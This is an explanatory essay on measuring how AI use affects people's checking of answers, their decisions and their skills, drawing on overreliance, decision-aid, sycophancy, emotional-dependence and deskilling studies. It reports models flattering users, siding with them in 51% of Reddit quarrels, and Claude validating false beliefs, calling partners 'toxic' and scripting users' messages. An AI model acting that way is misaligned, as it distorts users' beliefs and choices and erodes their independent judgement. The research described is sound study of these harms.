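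Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, some people also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest mazes (50 squares by 50). This fits the account, because tracing a highlighted route saves much more effort in a large maze than in a small one. However, the researchers had expected a benefit on medium mazes too. In later experiments, people also overrelied less when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer earned more money.

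Those explanations made errors unusually easy to see, because a wrong answer always came with a visible impossibility, such as a line going through a wall. A model that invents a fact can also invent a plausible reason for it, and its text contains no comparable sign of the error. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with AI advice based on more than one kind of data. People overrode wrong advice 40% of the time when it had no explanation and 38% when it had one, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations raised the overall score slightly, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

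People don't always check an AI's answers, even when checking is easy. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), gave people short reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and an AI assistant to consult. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with having no assistant, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People could have caught many of the wrong answers with a little arithmetic. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their performance in general, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

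This doesn't refute the cost-benefit account, since people may have badly underestimated how often the assistant was wrong. But it makes the account less reassuring. If people decide whether to check by guessing the chance of an error, and a fluent answer lowers their guess, they will skip worthwhile checks.

### What people report and what they click

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people, who described 936 occasions when they had used tools such as ChatGPT at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Much of the critical thinking they reported went into checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work.

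The survey can't establish that confidence in AI makes people think less, because an easy task may both raise their confidence and give them less to think about. People's accounts of their own checking may also be inaccurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but their stated reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions said they relied on the AI less, while people who used its explanations said they relied on it more. The tester should therefore record whether someone opened the evidence instead of asking whether they tend to.

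Browsing records suggest that few people check the sources of AI-written summaries. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, when Google showed AI-written summaries above some search results. People clicked a link inside the summary in about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

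The 1% figure doesn't measure overreliance. Many searches are for trivial facts, such as a giraffe's height, that don't need a second source. Google also doesn't show summaries at random, so the searches that produce them may need fewer clicks anyway. Still, people who never opened the link under an answer can't have used it to check the answer, and the link may have made the answer look well supported.

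Links may still be useful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ran an experiment with 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. When the answers came with sources, people relied less on the wrong ones. So sources seem to help in an experiment where people have a reason to consider each answer, but the browsing records suggest that it is hard to get people to use them the rest of the time.

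### When the model makes fewer mistakes

As models improve, people will probably check them less, and they will often be better off overall. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 claims in 100 and its user catches half of the errors, so she acts on 5 false claims. A better model is wrong on 1 claim in 100, and the user, who has come to expect correct answers, now catches only a tenth of the errors. She then acts on about 0.9 false claims in 100, even though she has become far more complacent.

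A fall in the share of errors that people catch is therefore not enough to show that they are worse off. But a better model's errors may also be harder to notice, because developers tend to remove the obvious ones first. The user who catches one error in ten may not notice that the model's answers have got worse when she uses it on a subject where it is weak. The harm an error can do matters too, since one unnoticed mistake about a child's dose can outweigh a hundred correct film recommendations.

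Rare errors are also hard to test for. To see how someone handles 30 natural errors from the better model, a tester would need 3,000 claims. Planting errors is much quicker, but frequent errors keep people alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found a similar effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. An experiment like the hotel review study, where the AI is wrong half the time, may therefore make people look more watchful than they would be at home.

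Airports deal with this by occasionally projecting an image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. An employer could similarly add a few false claims to weeks of ordinary model output, provided that staff agreed in advance and someone removed each false claim before anyone acted on it. But a few false claims are not enough to judge one person. If she rejects 3 out of 10, her true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

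### Leaving the page

People who want to check a claim often do it badly because they look for signs of quality on the page itself. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2019) compared how 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged unfamiliar websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and read it closely, and official-looking logos and web addresses often misled them. The fact checkers glanced at the site, then opened new tabs to see what others said about whoever ran it, a method Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*. They reached better conclusions in much less time.

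In one task, participants compared a page from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both pages looked professional. The fact checkers all judged the Academy more reliable, but more than half of the students preferred the College, though they could have found its history with one search.

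Lateral reading can be taught. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested six lessons with 499 American high-school students. Students who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than those in ordinary classes. This is a better result than Skitka got from telling people to verify, perhaps because the students learned a specific method and didn't have to work out for themselves where to look.

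A model's answer is in some ways harder to check than an unfamiliar website. It may blend several sources into one paragraph, and there is no group behind that paragraph whose history the reader can look up. Rereading it for signs of quality is even less useful than it is with a website, because models write false statements as smoothly as true ones. Asking the model whether it is sure isn't lateral reading, since the second answer comes from the same model. A different model is a little more independent, but it may have been trained on the same press release. The reader has to find a source for what the paragraph says, then check what other people say about that source.

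### A source-checking test

Four questions cover most of this:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say what the model claims?
3. Who else says so?
4. Is it current?

Suppose Ruth's model cites a 2023 paper and gives its trial result as a drop in the risk of the disease from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 with the drug. These figures are wrong, but Ruth can't find the mistake by comparing them with the headline. The headline said that the drug "halves the risk", which is true of both the model's figures and the real ones.

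She first searches for the paper's title in PubMed, a free index of medical research run by the US government, and finds it with the same authors, journal and year. This takes a minute, and a similar search in a legal database would have shown the lawyers that the six cases they cited did not exist. If she had found nothing, the claim might still have been true, but her only evidence for it would have been the model's answer.

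Then she opens the summary and looks for the numbers behind the percentage. In the trial, 40 of the 20,000 people who took a dummy pill fell ill, compared with 20 of the 20,000 who took the drug. That is 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the model's figures are ten times too high. She also notices that everyone in the trial was over 60. She is 45, so her risk may well be lower and the benefit smaller.

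For the third question, she searches for what others say about the drug. She finds nine news stories, but they all quote the same press release from the manufacturer, which paid for the trial, so they count as one source. A review by researchers with no link to the company is worth more than all nine. If there is no such review yet, she has learned that the claim rests on a single trial.

Finally, she looks for anything newer: a correction to the paper, a later trial, or a warning from a drug regulator. Suppose she finds a 2025 warning that the drug can cause bleeding in people who take blood thinners. The warning came out too late to be included in the trial, and the model may have left it out because most of its training data was older. Ruth takes a blood thinner, so this matters more to her than the factor of ten.

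All this might take her 15 minutes, which is reasonable for a drug she might take for years. She could skip all four questions for a claim about the boiling point of milk. If a claim matters but she has only a minute or two, the second question is probably the best one to check, because opening the source also answers the first.

To turn this into a test for other people, a tester could prepare 24 short answers from a model, each with a source. Sixteen are sound, and the other eight contain two examples of each flaw:

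| Planted flaw | What a good checker does |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't exist | Searches for it and reports finding nothing |
| The paper is real but gives a different figure | Opens it and corrects the figure |
| Several articles repeat one press release | Counts them as one source |
| A later study or warning has overtaken the claim | Finds the newer source and changes the conclusion |

Each person says what they think of the claim before seeing the answer, then reads the answer and has five minutes with a web browser but no model. They then say whether they would act on the claim and why. The tester uses the first judgement to calculate the two ratios, and a screen recording to see whether the person opened any web pages. Someone who rejects a false claim because it "sounds wrong" was lucky or already knew the subject, and hasn't shown that they can check it.

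As in the test of explanation, including sound answers keeps people from passing by rejecting everything. The tester should tell people only that some answers may be wrong, not how many. Even this warning makes people more suspicious than usual, so the test measures how well they check when they try. To see whether they check without a warning, the tester can give them a different task, such as writing a letter to a relative about the drug, include one flawed source among the materials, and watch whether they open it.

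As with explanation, the tester needs a comparison group. Even with one, a single session can't show whether months of use weaken the habit of checking, which Rani and colleagues tried to find out in a four-week study of false news. Afterwards, the tester has to tell everyone which claims were false, or somebody may go home believing a wrong figure about a medicine.

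## Testing whether the person decides and acts with more clarity

After 15 minutes of checking, Ruth knows that the drug helps about one person in 1,000, that everyone in the trial was over 60, and that the drug can cause bleeding in people on blood thinners, which she takes. She still has to decide what to do. Some people can explain an issue and check every source but still ask the model which option to take, when to phone the doctor and what to say.

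A person decides with clarity if she can do these things without the model:

- name her options, including doing nothing
- say what she knows about each one, and what she doesn't know
- say what matters most to her in this choice
- say what would change her mind
- carry out the decision without going back to ask about each step

Feeling sure isn't on the list. Colin is sure he wants the drug, but he can't say what he would lose by going without it. The man with early prostate cancer might say he is torn, because surgery could leave him incontinent and monitoring would keep him awake at night. He is still clear about the decision, because he knows what he is choosing between.

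### Measures from patient decision aids

Medical researchers have had to measure something like this for decades, because the best treatment often depends on what the patient cares about. They test *patient decision aids*, such as leaflets, videos and websites, which set out a choice, give evidence on each option's benefits and harms, and help patients work out how much those benefits and harms matter to them. Several measures from these trials would also work for language models.

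The *Decisional Conflict Scale*, which the nursing researcher Annette O'Connor published in 1995, measures how uncertain people feel about a choice and why. People respond to 16 statements, for example that they know the risks of each option, are clear about which benefits matter most, and are choosing without pressure. Answers range from "strongly agree" (0) to "strongly disagree" (4). The tester multiplies the average answer by 25 to get a score from 0 (no conflict) to 100.

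Researchers also quiz people on what they know, usually including how likely each outcome is. They ask people what matters to them and check whether the option they chose fits those values.

Stacey and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, reviewed trials of these aids for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Jenkins, in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*, reports that the review covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, including 104 trials added since the 2017 edition. *The Meaning of Screening*, a paper about an educational game on prenatal testing, gives the main results. People with a decision aid scored 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge, or about one more right answer on an eight-question quiz, and were nearly twice as likely to understand the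 risks accurately (a ratio of 1.94). They felt less decisional conflict, and their choices fitted their values better when the aid included exercises to clarify those values. The reviewers found no sign that the aids made people more anxious or more likely to regret their decision.

These results are encouraging, but the comparison was fairly easy. The other patients got usual care, which could mean general information or nothing, according to Cochrane's plain-language summary. In 161 of the trials, Stacey and colleagues couldn't tell from the reports whether patients and staff knew who had received the aid. A patient who knows she has had special help may say she feels better informed. This is less of a problem for the quiz because she has to get the answers right.

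Scores for clarity can also improve without a significant change in what people choose overall. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a 2019 review of 19 trials, found a small drop in decisional conflict but no significant change in how many men chose to have the test. The aids may have had no influence on the choice, or they may have persuaded some men to have the test and a similar number not to. In the second case, the total would stay the same even if every man had chosen better. To find out whether the men chose better, researchers would have to compare each man's choice with his values.

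The review can't show that asking a model has the same benefits, because experts wrote these decision aids in advance, whereas a model composes each answer when asked and can get the numbers wrong. Researchers could test this with the same design and measures by randomly giving patients a decision aid, a model or both.

### Scoring Colin and Ruth

Suppose a tester asks Colin and Ruth about the drug a week after they last used the model. Before either of them saw any figures, she had asked what would make a daily pill worthwhile. Colin said it would have to help at least one in 50 people like him. Ruth said that she would put up with a pill but was frightened of bleeding. The results (again invented) are:

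| | Colin | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Ask the doctor to prescribe the drug | Leave it for now, and raise it at her next blood-thinner appointment |
| Decisional conflict (0 to 100) | 6 | 28 |
| Knowledge (out of 5) | 1 | 5 |
| Choice fits what they said mattered | No | Yes |
| What would change their mind | "Nothing, really" | A much higher risk of the disease, if her doctor thought the bleeding manageable |
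| Questions to the model since deciding | 9 | 1 |

Colin strongly agreed with 12 of the 16 statements on the conflict scale and agreed with the other four, so his score is (4 ÷ 16) × 25, or about 6. Ruth gave four neutral answers because she doesn't know her own risk. On this scale alone, the model would seem to have helped Colin more than Ruth. He feels informed, but he still thinks the drug protects half of those who take it.

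His choice also conflicts with his own standard, since the drug helps one person in 1,000 and he wanted one in 50. The tester should point this out before marking him down, because people often find out what they value only when they face a real choice. He might reply that he made up the one in 50 on the spot, and that he would take a cheap pill with mild side effects for a much smaller chance of benefit. That would be a good answer, and giving it would make him clearer about what he wants.

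The last row also needs some interpretation, because the number of questions matters less than whether the person already had what she needed to answer them. Ruth asked one question, whether a different blood thinner would carry the same risk, because a friend had mentioned one. Colin asked whether to phone on Monday or Tuesday, how to begin the call, and whether he had been right to decide as he did.

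As with the other tests, the tester needs a comparison group before she can credit the model with any of this.

### Three distortions in 1.5 million conversations

Nobody has yet given such a test to large numbers of people who use language models to make decisions. The largest body of evidence comes from people's conversations with the models. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic at the time, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They presented the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

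They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, the three harms in their definition of disempowerment. To protect privacy, they had other Claude models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

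| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

"Severe" cases are quite extreme. For beliefs, they include confirming a delusion about a government plot. For value judgements, they involve people who systematically hand over their moral judgement, and for actions, people who hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives. Even so, Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

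The problem is most common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, though Anthropic's chart shows a figure closer to 9.5% for relationships. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which about 40% of all conversations involved.

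When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, and rarely by making things up. These beliefs were often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. With value judgements, the usual problem was that Claude judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic". With actions, the usual problem was that Claude wrote a complete script for the user. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages, including the emojis, with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. These users came back after each reply for the next message.

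In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, and many soon told Claude that they wished they had trusted their own intuition. Some had made a quarrel worse, and others had been blocked. The researchers know about these cases only from summaries that a model wrote, and the quotations in them are illustrative, not word for word.

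Claude seldom pushed people into any of this. Users asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and mostly accepted the answer, so Anthropic thinks making its models less flattering is necessary but won't be enough.

### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which they explain by comparing the model to a doctor. A doctor controls which medicines a patient can get and shapes how the patient understands her illness. The doctor could use this position to disempower her, but a good doctor uses it to help. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may get one that expresses exactly what she means.

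They counted a distortion as *actual* only if the conversation contained some evidence of it, such as regret or an action that the user took because of a false belief. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), but none of value judgements. On these figures, about 1 in 10 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs showed evidence of actual distortion, compared with about 1 in 50 for actions.

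The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the model. People who still hold a false belief don't know they have anything to report.

The figures could also be too high, because even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count of something rare. A severe rate of 0.076% for beliefs means about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly marked just one in 1,000 harmless conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,500 false alarms, more than the whole count. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that includes cases where it rated a moderate conversation as severe, and it doesn't show how often the model raised a false alarm. The severe rates are therefore best read as rough orders of magnitude. Classifier error less easily explains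 the contrast between relationships and software, though emotional conversations also give a classifier more to misread.

It is also unclear how much the three kinds overlap. If no conversation had more than one kind of severe potential, the combined rate would be about 1 in 700. If the rarer kinds occurred only in conversations that already had severe potential to distort beliefs, it would be 1 in 1,300.

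A more basic limit is that a transcript can't show what the person can do afterwards. Suppose two women ask Claude to write a message ending a relationship, and both reply "perfect, I'll send this". One has written many such messages and is tired, while the other has never managed to say anything difficult without help and has now missed a chance to learn. Their transcripts could be identical. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask each to write the next message alone and compare the results with those of similar women who never had a model to ask. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, and recommend interviews, studies across many conversations and randomised trials.

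Judging conversations one at a time can miss harm, even when each one looks excellent. A man might consult a model about every small decision and get sound, balanced advice each time, yet after a year he might no longer be willing to choose a restaurant by himself.

### Why people approve of these answers

The finding that users tend to approve of potentially distorting conversations comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. It held for all three distortions. The share of thumbs-up ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations well, presumably because they thought they had learned something.

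The high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, but they could also have more ordinary explanations. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and they tend to do so when an answer is unusually good or bad. They rate the whole conversation, so someone might approve of a clear explanation in the middle but not the verdict at the end. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that left the decision to her. It seems safe to conclude that most users didn't notice anything they disliked.

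Developers have reason to worry about this because they train models partly on what people prefer, often using a *preference model*, a program that scores answers roughly as people would. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a preference model pick the best one. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so it didn't favor such replies, as the thumbs-up data might suggest it would, but it didn't discourage them either.

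The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to either model. Users may have become more willing to discuss private troubles. Or, as models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, making personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

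### Flattery and the wish to come back

Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether agreeable answers change what people do, because they didn't control which answers people got. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled the answers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study of *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with or flattery of the user.

They first measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. Most of these models now have successors, and Anthropic says that sycophancy has been declining in newer versions of Claude.

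Three experiments followed. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the two versions of the chatbot in an earlier version of the paper. One chatbot treated whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated it as the opposite.

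The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the supportive replies than with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Likely to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

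Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the experiments with imagined quarrels, people also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Neither a warm, chatty style nor being told that the reply came from a human changed how right people felt.

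The experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery. No group got a balanced reply, partly because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. The supportive chatbot may have made people less willing to apologise than they would have been by themselves, or the critical one may have made them more willing. In the third experiment, some people may also have behaved quite well in the original conflict, and a chatbot that condemned them however they had behaved wouldn't have given them a clearer view of it.

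Still, the results are a good reason to distinguish confidence from clarity. Supportive replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so they probably left people surer of a decision while giving them less to base it on. A conflict scale would not detect this, since people who feel justified report little conflict. For disputes, the tester should therefore also ask people to state the other person's case in a way that the other person would accept.

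The word "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust in the adviser and the stated wish to use it again. The wish to return was about 13% stronger after a supportive conversation with GPT-4o. This is a plausible first step towards dependence, but people also want to return to an adviser who helped them. The researchers didn't test whether anyone became less able or less willing to handle a conflict alone.

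### Four weeks with a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed people for longer and measured *emotional dependence*, a different kind of dependence in which people feel they need the chatbot and are distressed without it. Someone could be able to decide whether to take a new job and still feel unable to do so until she has talked it over with the model.

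Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and a topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Participants used it for about 5 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

The effects of these assignments were small. After adjusting for time spent, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than people with text, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.03 points lower on loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4. Those who discussed personal topics scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness than those with a free choice of topic, but 0.06 points lower on dependence. The adjustment makes the voice results harder to interpret because the engaging voice led people to talk for longer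 (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), and longer use went with worse scores. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping them talking.

News coverage of such studies tends to focus on heavy users, who did score worse. In the statistical model, the coefficient for daily time using ChatGPT was +0.10 for emotional dependence, +0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising with other people. But people chose how long to talk, so someone who became lonelier during the month, perhaps after a break-up, may have turned to ChatGPT more as a result. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which can't account for later events.

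On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. The researchers point out that the holidays or the season could have caused either change, since everyone in the study used ChatGPT. Most people began with little emotional dependence (an average of 1.45 out of 5), so the study is better evidence about ordinary users who spend a few minutes a day with the model than about the small group who feel they can't manage without it.

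A tester could ask how a person feels about making the next decision alone. If Colin scores well on knowledge but dreads phoning the doctor without the model, teaching him more about the drug won't help much.

### Deferring without giving up the decision

People don't have to decide everything by themselves. A woman with an infected cut loses nothing important by taking the antibiotic her doctor recommends. How to treat the cut has a right answer that medical training helps to find, the doctor has looked at it, and a licensing body can act against a careless doctor.

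It is different if she has advanced cancer and must decide whether to have another round of chemotherapy, which might give her two more months, mostly spent feeling ill. The doctor knows the odds much better than she does, but she knows what those months are worth to her. If she relies on the doctor for the odds and decides for herself whether the extra time is worth it, she defers only on what the doctor knows better.

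She may also reasonably tell the doctor, "You decide." People who are exhausted or frightened often do, and some would approve of it on reflection. The decision is still hers if she knows roughly what she is handing over, has told the doctor what she cares about, and can take the decision back. In an acute crisis, such as when someone is at risk of suicide, Sharma and colleagues think that immediate safety should come before concerns about empowerment.

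A model meets fewer of these conditions than a good doctor. It may have the odds right, but it hasn't examined her, and it has only the wishes she thought to type. Patients usually don't have to work out for themselves whether their doctor is qualified, but users have to judge how reliable a model is on each subject. If she asks it what the side effects are, or what people in her position often find hard, she still makes the decision herself, but if she asks whether her life is worth prolonging, she hands the decision to the model.

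A tester can distinguish deference from surrender by changing the advice after the person has decided. Using an invented patient avoids interfering with a real medical decision. Suppose Ruth has decided that a 45-year-old on blood thinners should not take the drug. The tester shows Ruth a model's reply that emphatically recommends the drug but gives no new facts. Later, the tester shows her another reply with two new facts: the patient's risk of the disease is 50 in 1,000, and the patient's doctor can safely switch her to a treatment that doesn't interact with the drug.

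Someone who has handed the decision to the model will probably change it both times, because the model's recommendation has changed, while a stubborn person will change it neither time. Ruth should keep to her decision after the first reply and reconsider after the second, when halving the risk would spare one patient in 40.

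## Telling a lasting loss of skill from a temporary one

All of these tests give a score for one day, and a low score on the day a model becomes unavailable can have different causes. Suppose Helen, a solicitor, has spent a year reviewing contracts with a model that points out risky clauses. One morning the service is down, so she reviews a contract alone and finds 12 of its 20 risky clauses. Similar solicitors who have never used a model usually find 16 (the numbers are invented). She is dependent on the model that morning, but her firm can't tell from this one score whether to send her on a course, wait a few days or do nothing.

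### Four causes of the same drop

The outage may have disrupted her routine without reducing her knowledge of contracts. She is used to starting from the model's list, can't remember where the firm keeps its old checklist, and is annoyed.

She may also be making less effort. She could find 16 clauses, but she reads quickly and stops early, perhaps because she expects the model to be available again by lunchtime.

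If she qualified shortly before the firm bought the model, she may never have learned to spot some of the clauses, because the model always found them for her. Solicitors who started without a model learned to spot them in their first year.

Or she may have lost the skill. She found 16 a year ago, and may since have forgotten what some of the clauses look like because she hasn't had to look for them.

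The firm can distinguish these causes by testing her again after a delay, with payment for accuracy, and after some practice. The solicitors who never used a model should take the same tests, since payment and practice would probably raise their scores too. The table shows what would happen to the gap between Helen and them:

| Cause | Test two weeks later | Test with payment for each clause found | A few days of practice without the model |
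|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Mostly closes | Changes little | Closes within a contract or two |
| Reduced effort | Stays, if nothing depends on the result | Closes | Changes little unless she tries harder |
| Never learned | Stays | Stays | Closes at a beginner's pace |
| Lost | Stays or grows | Stays | Closes faster than a beginner's would |

If Helen works without the model for the two weeks before the delayed test, she gets practice, so a better score might mean she has relearned something. If she keeps using the model and again loses it without warning, the test repeats the disruption. It is better to tell her the date in advance and let her warm up on a contract that isn't scored.

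The last column relies on a finding by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later learned them again. Relearning took him less time, even when he could no longer recite the list. He measured the difference as *savings*:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) ÷ time to learn

If beginners need ten hours of training to find 16 clauses and Helen needs four, that 60% saving suggests, but doesn't prove, that she once had the skill. She may have learned something from a year of reading the model's lists. A record of her unaided work from before she had the model would be much better evidence.

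A real drop can have several causes at once. Helen may have forgotten two kinds of clause and be hurrying past two others, so payment would close about half of the gap. Most experiments can't separate the causes. For example, the drop that Liu and colleagues found right after people lost access to GPT-5 could combine disruption, low effort and missed practice.

### Four weeks of judging news with GPT-4o

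A longer study comes closer to telling them apart. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. The 67 people who completed the study took part in three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged four new items alone.

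The chatbot could search the web and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer. Accuracy on the items discussed rose by about 21 percentage points on average.

The study includes two unaided tests, which give different results:

| Unaided test | Change from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Before talking to the chatbot | −6.8 points |
| On new items, straight after talking to it | −15.3 points |

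The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 15.3%, but it should be 15.3 percentage points. The figure compares results on the test after the week 4 conversation with results on the same test after the week 0 conversation, so people had already talked to the chatbot once before the baseline test. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes the baseline as performance before the study started.

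The test before each conversation is closer to a test of lasting skill, because it came two weeks after the previous session. Scores on this test fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall came partly from short-term dependence or tiredness, and that people recovered somewhat between sessions.

The data don't establish this, though it is plausible. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, but a rough calculation that treats the tests as independent gives a range of about −3 to +20 for the true difference. People were presumably also tired at the end of the first session, so tiredness explains the decline only if the later sessions tired them more.

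Another possibility is that participants made less effort, since they earned $8 per session however well they judged the news. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, compared with 1.5 points for real ones. People may have become worse at recognising fakes, or they may have stopped looking closely and accepted anything that seemed plausible.

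Because the study had no group without AI, the decline might also have come from harder fakes in week 4. The whole study used only 49 items, so a few difficult ones could have made a noticeable difference.

Eighteen of the 67 people (27%) began by doubting the chatbot and later felt that it was teaching them. The paper says these people got worse while believing they had improved, but it doesn't give their scores separately, and the average decline doesn't show whether they got worse. The researchers' grouping of participants also looks unreliable, because they quote one person's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both growing scepticism towards the AI and growing dependence on it.

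Rani and colleagues also found that people did better on fake items afterwards when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions. The correlation was 0.29, so the questions account for about 8% of the variation in scores. The correlation only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047), and the researchers looked at up to 21 conversational strategies, so we would expect about one to reach that threshold by chance.

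Guiding questions correlated more strongly, at 0.46, with accuracy *before* the conversations. The researchers think this may show learning carried over from earlier sessions. But people who were already good at spotting fakes may have given answers that led the chatbot to ask more questions.

### Doctors who used AI to look for growths

The best-known evidence of deskilling among professionals comes from *colonoscopy*, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera. Doctors look for and remove *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

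In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The AI, Olympus's ENDO-AID, marks possible growths on the screen and isn't a language model. The researchers looked back at examinations done without AI and found that the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

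The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so this can't be a case of never having learned the skill. But the study compared two periods, and other things besides the use of AI changed between them.

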